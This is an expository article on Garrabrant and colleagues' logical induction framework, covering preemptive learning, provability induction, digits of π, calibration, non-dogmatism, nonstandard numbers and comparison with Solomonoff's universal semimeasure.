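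Suppose a program could do this. It would return at least 0.90 for a theorem, whose limit probability is 1, and at most 0.10 for a refutable sentence. A cutoff of 0.50 would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, whatever the program returned for the open sentences.

This program cannot exist, because it would give the wrong result for a sentence about itself. A technique that goes back to Kurt Gödel lets us write, in arithmetic, the sentence "the program's result for this sentence is low". If the result is low, the sentence is true. Arithmetic can reproduce the program's finite calculation step by step, so the sentence is also provable from the axioms, and the result should have been high. If the result is high, the same calculation refutes the sentence, and the result should have been low.

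It follows that no program can compute, for every sentence, a date by which its price has settled. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit. We could choose a margin of 0.10, run the logical inductor up to that day, and read off the limit probability to within 0.10. No program can compute such dates even for the theorems alone, as the earlier result about waiting times showed.

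From some day on, each price stays within 0.10 of its limit, but no general method can identify that day, either in advance or after it has passed.

### A guess that may change once more

A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that approaches it, with no general way to tell when a guess is close enough. The limit probabilities are of this type, and the daily prices are the guesses.

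A simpler reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues mention makes the idea easier to see. It gives every sentence probability 0 and changes this to 1 when it finds a proof. Each guess changes at most once and is then correct for good, in the sense that theorems end at 1 and all other sentences at 0. But while a sentence stands at 0, the reasoner cannot generally tell whether a proof is still to come. If there is none, 0 was the final guess from the start, and it may never find that out. (Its limit is also not coherent, because an open sentence and its negation both stay at 0.)

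A logical inductor's price can change many more times than this, and in both directions. The discussion post *Prior over assertions* explains why the direction matters. Solomonoff's predictor can be approximated from below. Whenever a program is found to produce an outcome, its weight is added to that outcome's total, so the total never falls and is always a lower bound on the final value. This fails for probabilities over mathematical theories, because a theory may contribute to the probability of many sentences and later prove contradictory, and its contribution must then be removed. The totals still converge, but none of them is a lower or upper bound on the final value.

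A logical inductor's prices have the same weakness. A price of 0.80 today does not guarantee that the limit is at least 0.70, or even that it is above 0.

### Preemptive learning

A logical inductor can never know that a price has reached its final value, but it has some reason to trust its current prices because they are guaranteed to reflect predictable changes before long. Garrabrant and colleagues call this preemptive learning.

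The guarantee covers any efficiently computable sequence, which is a sequence of sentences whose nth member a program can write down in time polynomial in n. Writing a sentence down can be far quicker than finding out whether it is true. The theorem compares the price of the nth sentence on day n with the highest price that the sentence will reach on that day or later:

lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (sup Pₘ(φₙ) over all m ≥ n).

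Here "sup" means that highest price, or the level the price comes arbitrarily close to if there is no highest one. The "lim inf" of a sequence of numbers is the highest level that the numbers eventually stay above, give or take any small margin. So if the price of every sentence far enough along the sequence of sentences will reach 0.70 at some time, the price of the nth sentence on day n must already be at least about 0.70 once n is large.

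This is again because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high, this time with a new sentence for each purchase. Suppose that every sentence's price eventually reaches 0.70, but that infinitely many sentences are still below 0.60 on their own day. A trader buys a share of one such sentence, waits until its price is 0.70, sells, and looks for another. It gains at least 10 cents each time and never has more than 60 cents at risk. The trader would exploit the prices if it used gradual orders instead of these sharp thresholds.

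A matching equation covers falls in price. If the price of every sentence far enough along in the sequence will drop to 0.20 at some time, then each of those sentences must already be priced at about 0.20 or lower on its own day.

Prices can still change a lot, provided that nobody with a trader's computing time could have predicted the direction. Suppose half the sentences in a sequence are true and half are false, with no efficient way to tell which. All of them might be priced at 0.50 until a proof or refutation comes, and then move to 1 or 0. The false ones never rise above 0.50, so the theorem does not require a higher price for them. Since the true ones look no different beforehand, their price can be 0.50 as well. Each price will turn out to be off by 0.50, but a trader cannot profit from the error.

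The theorem is also silent about any single sentence, because it describes only what happens far along a sequence.

A related result, persistence of knowledge, covers sequences of sentences whose limit probabilities follow a pattern that a program can compute efficiently. If the limits are 0.25 for every odd-numbered sentence and 0.75 for every even-numbered one, then for any margin, such as 0.01, there is a point in the sequence beyond which the price of the nth sentence is within that margin of its limit on day n and every day after. Convergence alone wouldn't guarantee this, because it would allow infinitely many sentences in the sequence to have the right price on day n, a very different price for the next thousand years, and then the right price again.

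### A reasoner that starts with a complete prior

Bayesian updating, the standard method for learning from observations, also produces probabilities that change over time. But a Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior that assigns a probability to every combination of hypothesis and possible evidence, and each observation only rules out the combinations it contradicts.

A prior over a hypothesis H and a possible observation E might give 0.20 to both being true, 0.30 to H without E, 0.10 to E without H, and 0.40 to neither, so the probability of H is 0.50. When the reasoner observes E, only the cases with probabilities 0.20 and 0.10 remain, and the probability of H rises to 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. The prior had already determined this figure, and the corresponding figure for every other possible course of events, so the reasoner only had to learn which one was actual.

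A complete prior over mathematical claims would have to be a coherent distribution, so the reasoner could never learn anything from a proof. A logical inductor approaches such a distribution but never starts with one, and its prices on any given day don't specify what to believe after each possible later proof.

The two also differ in how they recover from mistakes. A Bayesian reasoner that gives a hypothesis probability 0 can never raise that probability, because rescaling 0 leaves 0. A logical inductor can price a sentence at 0 one day and at 0.90 on a later day. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm depends on this, because it prices every sentence at 0 until the sentence comes up in an order.

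### Coherence in the limit before logical induction

Before logical induction, Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) described a computable method whose probabilities also become coherent in the limit. It builds mathematical theories at random.

The method draws sentences one at a time, forever, from a random process that favors short sentences. It keeps a sentence only if it is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is eventually kept. Suppose each draw has a 0.003 chance of producing A and a 0.001 chance of producing its negation, and no other sentence affects whether either can be kept. Whichever of the two is drawn first rules out the other, so the probability of A is 0.003/(0.003 + 0.001), or 0.75.

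Demski proved that these probabilities obey the laws of logic. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory, so the process is certain to draw and keep it eventually, which gives it probability 1. If A implies B, then a theory that contains A can never rule out B, and the process will eventually add B too. So B is at least as probable as A.

No program can carry out this process exactly, because it would have to determine whether a growing theory will ever lead to a contradiction. Demski's approximation limits how long it searches for one. To estimate the probability of A, it builds a random theory until either A or its negation appears, removing the latest sentence whenever it finds a contradiction. It records which one appeared and starts again with a longer time limit. Early samples often contain contradictions that the search missed, but these become rarer as the limit grows,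 and the share of samples that contain A approaches A's true probability under the method. The probabilities are therefore coherent and limit-computable, like those of a logical inductor.

The difference is in the probabilities a method gives before the limit, which coherence in the limit barely constrains. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) give the example of a program that takes a number n and outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. It cannot output both 0 and 1 for the same n. But a method could give probability 1 to both "the output for 7 is 0" and "the output for 7 is 1", correct itself only after running the program on 7, and still be coherent in the limit. Its probabilities would be useless to anyone who wanted an estimate because the program takes too long to run.

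To rule this out, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in that paper that a method should also recognise such patterns in time. For each n, exactly one of three claims is true: the program's output for n is 0, it is 1, or it is neither. All three are quick to write down. Their condition requires that the probabilities assigned to these three claims at stage n add up to nearly 1 once n is large, however long the program takes to run.

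The post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes how they met this condition. They changed Demski's method to draw random programs that print sentences, instead of drawing the sentences themselves. A single short program can print an endless series of theorems, so one draw can bring in the whole series, including theorems whose proofs are far too long to find. If the program is 40 bits long, each draw has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of picking it. At stage 45 the method makes 2⁴⁵ draws, so it can expect to pick the program about 32 times. The method discards programs that contradict the series as it finds the contradictions, but it keeps the series because everything in it is provable.

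The condition still covers only patterns in what the axioms prove, such as which claims exclude each other or are equivalent. Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out that a method could meet it and still fail to give a sensible probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. The estimate of 0.10 depends on how often similar claims are true, and they had no reason to expect their method to find it.

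## The digits of π: what is learned before the proofs arrive

A logical inductor arrives at the estimate of 0.10 if the digit is too far out for any trader to predict. If a trader has time to compute the digit, the inductor must eventually get it right. This second result follows from a guarantee about theorems.

### Theorems that are easy to write down

A program can quickly write down a series of theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. The deductive process might need 10 days to reach the first proof, 100 days to reach the second and 10ⁿ days to reach the nth. A reasoner that waited for the proofs would fall further behind the program with each theorem.

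A logical inductor does not have to wait, because of a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. For every efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on,

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the axioms refute every sentence in the sequence, the price tends to 0 instead. The length of the proofs makes no difference. Once n is large enough, the price of a provable nth sentence is close to 1 on day n, even if the proof is still 10ⁿ − n days away.

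The trader that enforces this buys a share of a sentence if the sentence's price on its own day is below 0.90, then waits for the proof before buying again. Each share costs less than 90 cents and ends up worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains more than 10 cents on each and never has more than 90 cents at risk. If the price fell below 0.90 on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for 0.99 or any threshold below 1.

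The trader may have to wait a very long time for proofs. If it buys the third sentence on day 3, the proof comes on day 1,000. If it then buys the next sentence on day 1,001, that proof doesn't come until day 10¹⁰⁰¹. The definition of exploitation sets no deadline, so even this trader suffices for the argument. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it to keep the proof simple, and they note that a cleverer trader would profit sooner.

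The trader has to detect when a proof has arrived, but checking whether the list of proofs settles a sentence can take longer than a trader is allowed. On day n, it therefore runs this check on each day's list so far for at most n steps each, and treats the sentence as open if no check succeeds in time. It may detect a proof late, but it eventually detects every proof and never counts an open sentence as proved.

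Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the program that writes the theorems to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for finding formulas without rigorous proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he had good reason to trust the next ones, even if he couldn't prove them.

The choice of day n for the nth sentence is arbitrary. A program that can write down the nth sentence in polynomial time can do the same for the n²th, so provability induction also applies to the sequence φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on. For large n, the inductor must therefore assign the n²th sentence a probability near 1 on day n. The same is true for n³ or any other fixed power.

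### A program with three possible outputs

In another example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove that it always does. For any single input, running the program and recording the result gives a proof. The sentence "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down without running the program. By provability induction, the probability a logical inductor gives it on day n is close to 1 for large n, however slow the program is.

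The separate claims that the output is 0, that it is 1 and that it is 2 are harder, because each is true for some inputs and false for others. By a different theorem, if the axioms prove, for every n, that exactly one of the three claims is true, then the probabilities the inductor assigns them on day n add up to nearly 1 once n is large.

Suppose the three prices are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. A trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents. Once the deductive process has listed the program's output, exactly one of the shares is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is 10 cents ahead whichever output it is. If the prices add up to 1.10, the trader sells one share of each and again gains 10 cents.

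This is the condition on three claims from *Inductive Coherence*, but the theorem covers any fixed number of claims. Garrabrant and colleagues extend it to all linear relationships between sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true. If program B reports an error on n only when program A outputs 0 on n, the price of "A outputs 0 on n" eventually becomes at least about as high as the price of "B reports an error on n".

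The requirement that the three prices sum to 1 does not determine each price. They could be 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, or all equal. If the reasoner learns that an output of 2 is unlikely for some input, the other two prices have to rise to make up the difference, but how much each rises depends on other patterns.

### Digits that a trader can compute

A program can turn the sentences "the nth digit of π is a 7" into a sequence of theorems by computing each digit and writing the sentence if it is true and its negation otherwise. If the program runs in time polynomial in n, provability induction applies, and the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth sentence written tends to 1. For large n, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to nearly 1, so the probability of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n must be near 1 when the digit is a 7 and near 0 when it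 is not.

Programs that are fast enough have existed for as long as there have been computers. One method uses John Machin's formula from 1706:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239).

Each arctan can be written as an infinite series. In the slower of the two, every term is less than 1/25 of the one before, so seven terms add nearly ten correct digits, and reaching the nth digit takes about 0.7 × n terms. Calculating one term to n digits takes roughly n steps, so the total number of steps grows roughly as n². A trader allowed n³ steps on day n has a billion on day 1,000, which is more than enough.

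If the inductor kept assigning these sentences a probability of 0.10, such a trader could exploit it, like the bookmaker in Eells's objection, by betting on digits the trader had already computed.

Polynomial-time traders can predict the nth digit of π on day n without difficulty. The summary at the start of *Logical Induction* can easily give the opposite impression, because Garrabrant and colleagues write there that an inductor learns to give "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent for large n, if late digits are difficult to predict. Their worked example later in the paper uses digits much further out.

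### Digits that no trader can reach

In that example, the sentence for day n is about the digit of π at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61. The fourth is 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3, which has far too many digits to write out.

The sentences stay short because they contain the definition of the function instead of the position itself, so they form an efficiently computable sequence. Each can be proved or refuted, so its price converges to 1 or 0, but presumably no trader can compute which by day n.

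Preemptive learning implies that if each price will stay at 0.10 for a long time before the digit is known, it must already be near 0.10 on day n. But preemptive learning doesn't explain why the price would be at 0.10 at all.

Garrabrant and colleagues define what it means for a sequence of sentences to look random to a particular inductor. They consider every way of selecting sentences to bet on. A selection gives the ith sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity so that the selection never runs out. The rule for the weights must be efficiently computable and can depend continuously on the prices up to day i. One selection might give full weight to every even-numbered sentence, and another might give more weight to sentences with low prices.

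Let Tᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such selection,

(w₁T₁ + … + wₙTₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n → ∞.

In other words, the fraction of true sentences picked by any efficient method approaches p in the long run. If someone decided whether each sentence was true by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p, the resulting sequence would meet this definition with probability 1.

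By the theorem, if an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(φₙ) → p. For the Ackermann digits of π, p would be 0.10, so the probability assigned to a 7 on day n tends to 10 per cent.

The proof again uses a trader. Suppose the frequency is 0.10 but the price on day n is below 0.08 infinitely often. A trader buys on those days, never holding more than one share in total whose outcome is still unknown. The amounts it buys are a selection of the permitted kind, so by the definition of pseudorandomness, a tenth of its shares win in the long run. It pays less than 80 dollars for its first 1,000 shares, and if a tenth of them win, they are worth 100 dollars. Early bad luck can cost it only a finite amount, because the fraction of its shares that win settles at a tenth. If prices were above 0.12 infinitely often, a trader could profit by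 selling.

Provability induction is a special case of this theorem. Any selection from a sequence of theorems contains only true sentences, so the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1.

The definition also separates the two kinds of question about π. For "the nth digit of π is a 7", a program can compute the digits and give weight 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the rest. It then selects only true sentences, although only about a tenth of the sequence is true, so the sequence is not pseudorandom. No such program seems possible for the Ackermann digits, but Garrabrant and colleagues assume this and do not prove it. Mathematicians have not even proved that 7s make up a tenth of the digits of π.

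### Calibration, and biases that can remain

A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims it gives a probability of 0.80 are true, and likewise for other probabilities. A logical inductor has a version of this property for any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences. Suppose the probability it gives the nth sentence on day n is between 0.75 and 0.85 infinitely often. If the share of true sentences among these settles on a value, that value lies between 0.75 and 0.85. If the share never settles, it keeps returning to that range or arbitrarily close to it.

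Calibration is easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner has assigned a probability of 0.80 to 100 sentences, and only 60 of them are true. If it also assigns 0.80 to 100 obvious truths, then 160 of the 200 sentences are true, which is exactly 80 per cent.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, which they call unbiasedness. For any selection of the kind used to define pseudorandomness, take the weighted average of each sentence's price on its own day minus its truth value. If this average settles, it settles at 0. The reasoner that padded its record would fail this test if it kept doing so, because a selection of only the obvious truths would have prices that were 0.20 too low on average.

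If the average never settles, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps coming back arbitrarily close to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain Ackermann digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner that cannot predict these digits should price every sentence at 0.50.

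Suppose the clusters happen to alternate, starting with a false one. After four clusters, 1,010 of the 1,111 sentences are true, or 91 per cent. After the fifth, 1,010 of 11,111 are true, or 9 per cent. The reasoner's price of 0.50 looks much too low after the fourth cluster and much too high after the fifth, although it was sensible all along. The share of true sentences passes through 50 per cent on each swing, so the swings are consistent with the theorem.

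A further theorem guarantees that the average bias converges to 0, but it requires good feedback. The selected sentences must be far enough apart that a program can work out whether each one is true by about the day of the next. Its running time, in steps, can be at most a fixed multiple of the next selected day's number.

Suppose finding out whether the kth sentence is true takes 2ᵏ steps. Selecting sentences 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on meets the condition. Sentence 4 takes 16 steps and sentence 16 takes 65,536, so each result is available in time for the next price. The inductor's errors on these sentences must average out to 0. The theorem does not cover the sentences in between, so a bias may remain there. Garrabrant and colleagues say the prices of those sentences may be pure guesswork if the frequency of truth among them keeps swinging and no efficient program can predict the swings.

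"Logical Induction" can still show that 0.50 is the right price for the clusters, by weakening the definition of pseudorandomness. A bettor who buys a share in each of a billion sentences from the same cluster has in effect made one bet a billion times. The weaker definition therefore considers only selections that put a limited total weight on the sentences between any day n and a much later day, by which the outcome of the nth sentence can be known. This excludes selections that put ever more weight on ever larger clusters. If the Ackermann digits are as hard to predict as they seem, about half of the selected weight then falls on true sentences, and the price on day n tends to 0.50. This version of the theorem also allows the frequency of true sentences to vary, for example between 0.30 for odd-numbered sentences and 0.60 for even-numbered ones.

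### An objection to learning the digits on time

In 2026 a researcher who works on extensions of logical induction objected that the criterion is far too demanding for a limited reasoner. The researcher agrees that such a reasoner should learn that every decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3, which a short general argument shows. But the digits of π have no such known pattern, and nobody can improve a guess at the hundredth digit by looking at the ninety-nine before it. On this view, a sensible reasoner would notice that the binary digits look random and give each a probability of 0.50 until it computed that digit. A logical inductor must instead predict the nth digit correctly by day n, at least for large n.

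A method like Machin's can compute the nth digit of π by day n, so the inductor does not have to guess it from earlier digits. It only has to stop treating the digit as random once a trader could have computed it.

In the sequence of questions about position 2ⁿ, the binary digit at position 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) comes up on day 40. Known methods would need more than a trillion steps to find it, and the time they need for position 2ⁿ grows faster than any power of n. If the digits at these positions are pseudorandom, the prices in this sequence tend to 0.50. In the sequence of questions about position n, the same digit comes up on day 2⁴⁰, and the prices must tend to the correct values. An inductor can therefore price the digit at 0.50 early on and correctly later, as the objection requires. It doesn't have to get any particular digit right by a given date, because both guarantees apply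 only in the limit.

The objection's further claim, that some trader could profit from any computable sequence the inductor has not learned, is too broad. The Ackermann digits are computable, but as far as anyone knows, no trader could compute them in time.

The suggested remedy for the criterion's excessive demands is to limit it to traders with short programs. This would not help with π, because a program that computes its digits is only a few lines long. A tighter time limit might help. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method would work just as well with traders whose computing time grows only in proportion to n. If the nth digit can't be computed that fast, an inductor built from these traders could keep treating it as random on day n.

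Other theories of limited reasoners have similar requirements. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) considers agents that repeatedly face decisions, including bets on remote digits of π. Roughly, it requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those that deliver the high rewards they predict. A program that computes the digits in time and predicts winning the bets is one such hypothesis, so this agent could not ignore it forever either.

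The objection is stronger against the use of polynomial time as a whole. A trader can take n² steps on day n, or n¹⁰⁰, and the inductor has to withstand every such trader. It must eventually price the n²th, n³th and n¹⁰⁰th digits correctly on day n. A reasoner that can take only n³ steps on day n is limited in the ordinary sense, but it cannot be a logical inductor, because a logical inductor must do more computation than each trader it faces.

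## The consistency of arithmetic: sentences no proof settles

A program with enough time can compute any digit of π, so the probability of a sentence about a digit converges to 0 or 1. Other sentences of arithmetic have neither a proof nor a refutation. The best-known example is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which means that no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

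Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. It cannot disprove it either, because its axioms are true of the whole numbers, so everything they prove about whole numbers is true. If they proved that a contradiction can be derived from them, then one really could be.

### Any given length, but not every length

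By contrast, if no contradiction has a proof of at most 100 symbols, a program can prove this by checking every string of up to 100 symbols. The same method works for any fixed length, but the check soon becomes impractical as the length grows.

The sentence "no proof of a contradiction has 10ⁿ or fewer symbols" is quick to write down for every n, and each such sentence is a theorem. By provability induction, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n therefore tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues state this for every computable function f in place of 10ⁿ, however fast it grows. They imagine a function that tries a new way of finding a contradiction on each input. A logical inductor comes to assign high probability to each attempt failing, no matter how long the attempt would run.

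The same holds for other consistent theories, including stronger ones. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that sees only theorems of Peano arithmetic still learns to expect no contradiction from ZFC proofs up to any computable length.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this alone is not impressive, because a reasoner could do as well by trusting every theory until it found a contradiction. But that reasoner would trust many inconsistent theories for far too long. Suppose a program quickly writes down a series of inconsistent theories, and the shortest contradiction in the nth has 10ⁿ symbols. The sentence "the nth theory is inconsistent" is a theorem, since writing out the contradiction proves it. The probability the inductor gives it on day n therefore tends to 1 as n grows, long before anyone could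 find the contradiction.

None of this determines the probability of the general claim that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction. No proof settles that claim either way, so provability induction does not apply to it. Its limit probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

### Buying at every halving

This follows from a theorem called non-dogmatism. For every sentence φ, P∞(φ) is below 1 unless the axioms prove φ, and above 0 unless they refute it.

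To see why, suppose the axioms do not refute a sentence but its price tends to 0. A trader starts with a dollar. It buys one share when the price falls to 0.50, another at 0.25, another at 0.125, and so on. After twenty purchases it has spent less than a dollar and owns twenty shares. It is ahead by more than 19 dollars in every plausible world where the sentence is true, and at least one such world always exists because the axioms never refute the sentence. As the price keeps falling, the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its losses never exceed a dollar, so it exploits the prices. The same strategy applied to the sentence's negation shows that the limit cannot be 1 unless the axioms prove the sentence.

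Bayesian statisticians have a similar principle, Cromwell's rule, which is that a reasoner should not give probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A logical inductor can break this rule on any particular day, but it cannot keep breaking it for the same sentence forever.

A theory with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, needs a stronger guarantee. If each axiom had an independent probability of 0.50, ten of them would all be true with probability 1/1,024, and the whole theory would have probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues' uniform non-dogmatism theorem rules this out. If a program can list sentences that are jointly consistent with the axioms, their limit probabilities are all at least some fixed positive number. When the nth sentence is "the first n axioms of ZFC are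 all true", this gives the whole of ZFC a positive probability, provided it is consistent.

The proof uses a family of traders. One of them buys up to 100 shares in sentences from the list, but only at less than a cent each. It spends at most a dollar, and some plausible world always makes the whole list true, so if it fills its order, it is ahead by at least 99 dollars in that world. Other traders in the family aim for larger profits, with no upper limit on the target. If the limit probabilities had no positive floor, every trader would eventually fill its order. No one of these traders exploits the prices by itself, because each stops at its target. But a single trader can combine half the orders of the one that aims for 2 dollars, a quarter for 8, an eighth for 24, and so on. The tenth aims for 10,240 dollars and has a weight of 1/1,024, so it contributes 10 dollars. Later ones contribute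 more, so the combined trader's possible gain has no limit, while it can lose at most a dollar.

### A floor that depends on complexity

Non-dogmatism allows limit probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The Occam bounds, also due to Garrabrant and colleagues, limit how close they can be for a given sentence. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, in some fixed programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. Then there is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that

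P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^−κ(φ) if the axioms do not refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^−κ(φ) if they do not prove it.

If one sentence takes a program of 100 bits and another takes 110, the floor for the second is 1,024 times lower. The floor depends on the program's length rather than the sentence's, so a sentence with a million symbols in a regular pattern can have a short program and therefore a fairly high floor.

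The trader behind this bound sets aside up to 2^−κ(φ) dollars for each sentence φ. These amounts add up to at most a dollar, because no program is the beginning of another. If the shortest program for a sentence is 3 bits long, the limit is 12.5 cents, so a trader buying 100 shares must wait until the price is below an eighth of a cent. No program can compute κ for every sentence, but the trader can keep running more programs and use the shortest one found so far that outputs the sentence. The amount it sets aside therefore never goes down. If no constant C worked, traders of this kind could be combined as before to exploit the prices.

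Since the theorem gives no value for C, we can learn little from it about any single sentence. A fairly short program can output the sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but the lower bound on that sentence's probability could still be tiny.

### A program that never halts

A program can go through all the proofs from the Peano axioms in order of length and halt if it finds one that ends in a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this program runs forever, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it does. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

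The sentence "the search halts within 10ⁿ steps" is false for every n, and running the program for that many steps refutes it. The probability a logical inductor assigns to it on day n therefore tends to 0 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any computable deadline and any efficiently computable sequence of programs that never halt.

"Logical Induction" also shows that if every program in such a sequence halts, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" tends to 1, and that if the axioms prove that none of them halts, it tends to 0. Some programs run forever, but the axioms don't prove that they do. These are hard to tell apart from programs that halt after an enormous number of steps, and the inductor learns to put a low price on the claim that a program of either kind will halt soon.

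"The search halts some day" is another matter, because the axioms do not refute it. By non-dogmatism its limit probability is positive. Suppose it is 0.20. Someone who is sure that the search never halts might sell a share every day, but this would not exploit the prices. As with any open sentence, no proof ever rules out the worlds in which the seller loses, so the possible loss has no bound. (An agent in a later section can, for a similar reason, forever expect to act later.)

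### Numbers larger than every ordinary number

These probabilities look incoherent, because a search that halts must halt at some step. "The search halts" has probability 0.20, but for every number N, "the search halts within N steps" has limit probability 0.

But the limit probabilities are a distribution over complete consistent extensions of the axioms, and some of these contain "the search halts" together with "it does not halt within 1 step", "it does not halt within 2 steps" and so on for every ordinary number. These extensions are strange but consistent, because Peano arithmetic proves each of the sentences about particular numbers and does not refute "the search halts".

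Every consistent set of sentences describes some mathematical structure. The structure for this one contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by nonstandard numbers, which are larger than all of them. The nonstandard numbers obey all the Peano axioms, so we can add and multiply them, and each is either even or odd. In this structure the search halts after a nonstandard number of steps, and the contradiction it finds has a nonstandard length. No real computer could run for that many steps, and nobody could write out the contradiction.

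More axioms of the same type would not rule out these numbers. Suppose we introduce a new number c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof can use only finitely many of these, say up to c > 1,000, and the ordinary number 1,001 satisfies all of those. So no proof can derive a contradiction from the axioms, and some structure must satisfy them all.

The list of proofs therefore never provides evidence against nonstandard numbers. In the example, extensions in which the search halts after a nonstandard number of steps have a total weight of 0.20, and those in which it never halts have the remaining 0.80, so halting after an ordinary number of steps has a weight of 0.

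Besides coherence, Gaifman proposed requiring that the probability of a claim about all numbers approach 1 as a reasoner sees more of its instances confirmed. A logical inductor does not meet this condition. For every N, it becomes certain that the search has not halted by step N, yet it gives "the search never halts" a probability of only 0.80.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with a coherent limit can meet Gaifman's condition. To see why, suppose one did. Each sentence gets a label that starts as "low", turns to "high" when the sentence's probability rises above 0.60, and turns back to "low" when it falls below 0.40. If the probability converges, the label changes only finitely many times. Gödel's technique lets us write the sentence "from some day on, this sentence's label is always low".

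Suppose the label is low on every day from day 500 on. Each day's label can be checked, so by Gaifman's condition the probability of this claim about all those days must approach 1. The claim implies the sentence, so the sentence's probability must also approach 1, which would turn the label to "high". If the label is instead high from some day on, the same reasoning shows that the sentence's probability must approach 0, which would turn the label to "low". Both cases are impossible. Therefore, for any computable method with a coherent limit, there must be some true claims about all numbers whose probability does not approach 1, even though the probability of each instance does.

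### Learning from observations

Sentences that the axioms leave undecided also let a logical inductor learn from data. Garrabrant and colleagues add to the language an endless series of symbols, b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, that the axioms don't mention. Each can stand for a yes-or-no observation, such as whether it rained on a certain day. The limit probability of the string 011, for example, is that of the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃".

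They compare these probabilities with the universal semimeasure, the basis of Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Imagine running a computer on a program chosen by endless coin tosses. The semimeasure M gives each string the chance that the computer's output begins with it. (It is only a "semi" measure because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of 010 and 011 can add up to less than that of 01.) The theorem is that, for some positive constant C and every finite string σ,

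P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ).

This is known as domination. Suppose the observations follow a pattern that a program can print, such as 010101... M gives every beginning of this sequence at least some fixed positive probability, because a run of coin tosses might produce the program. By domination, P∞ does too, with a minimum of, say, 1/1,000. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each conditional on the bits before it. If the correct next bit had a probability below 0.90 on 66 occasions, the product would fall below 1/1,000, so this can happen at most 65 times, however long the sequence is. The limit probabilities would therefore be high for nearly every correct bit. The same holds for any computable pattern, although a complicated one might have many more exceptions.

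The proof again uses a trader that buys underpriced shares, for example shares in strings priced at less than a hundredth of what M gives those strings. Weighted by M, a dollar's worth of these shares pays more than 100 dollars on average, so they pay at least that much on some sequence of observations. The axioms don't rule out any sequence, so this one stays plausible.

M does not dominate P∞ in return. A sequence of bits can encode a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic by giving the truth value of each sentence in turn. By uniform non-dogmatism, P∞ gives the set of such sequences positive probability. M gives it probability 0, because otherwise a program fed with coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing such an extension, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore reject the simpler plan of conditioning M on more and more axioms of arithmetic, since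 the probability of the axioms would tend to 0 and probabilities conditional on them could behave badly.

### Which limits are possible

A universal inductor is a logical inductor that starts with no axioms and never receives a proof. As *What are universal inductors again* explains, its sentences are about the bits of an infinite string, and on each day its prices form a probability distribution over such strings. It treats bits that no trader has considered yet like fair coin tosses. We can turn it into an inductor for Peano arithmetic by matching bits to sentences of arithmetic and conditioning on the bits of sentences as they are proved. We can use the same universal inductor for ZFC.

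Another researcher has proved that the limits of universal inductors are dense among all probability measures on infinite strings of bits, in the topology of weak convergence. Written out, for every such measure μ, every finite list of bounded continuous functions f₁, …, fₖ and every ε > 0, some universal inductor has a limit ν with

|E_ν(fᵢ) − E_μ(fᵢ)| < ε for every i.

Here E_μ(f) is the average value of f under μ. A function is continuous if, for any desired accuracy, finitely many bits of a string determine its value to that accuracy. So for any coherent probabilities assigned to finitely many statements about the bits, some inductor's limit comes as close to them as required.

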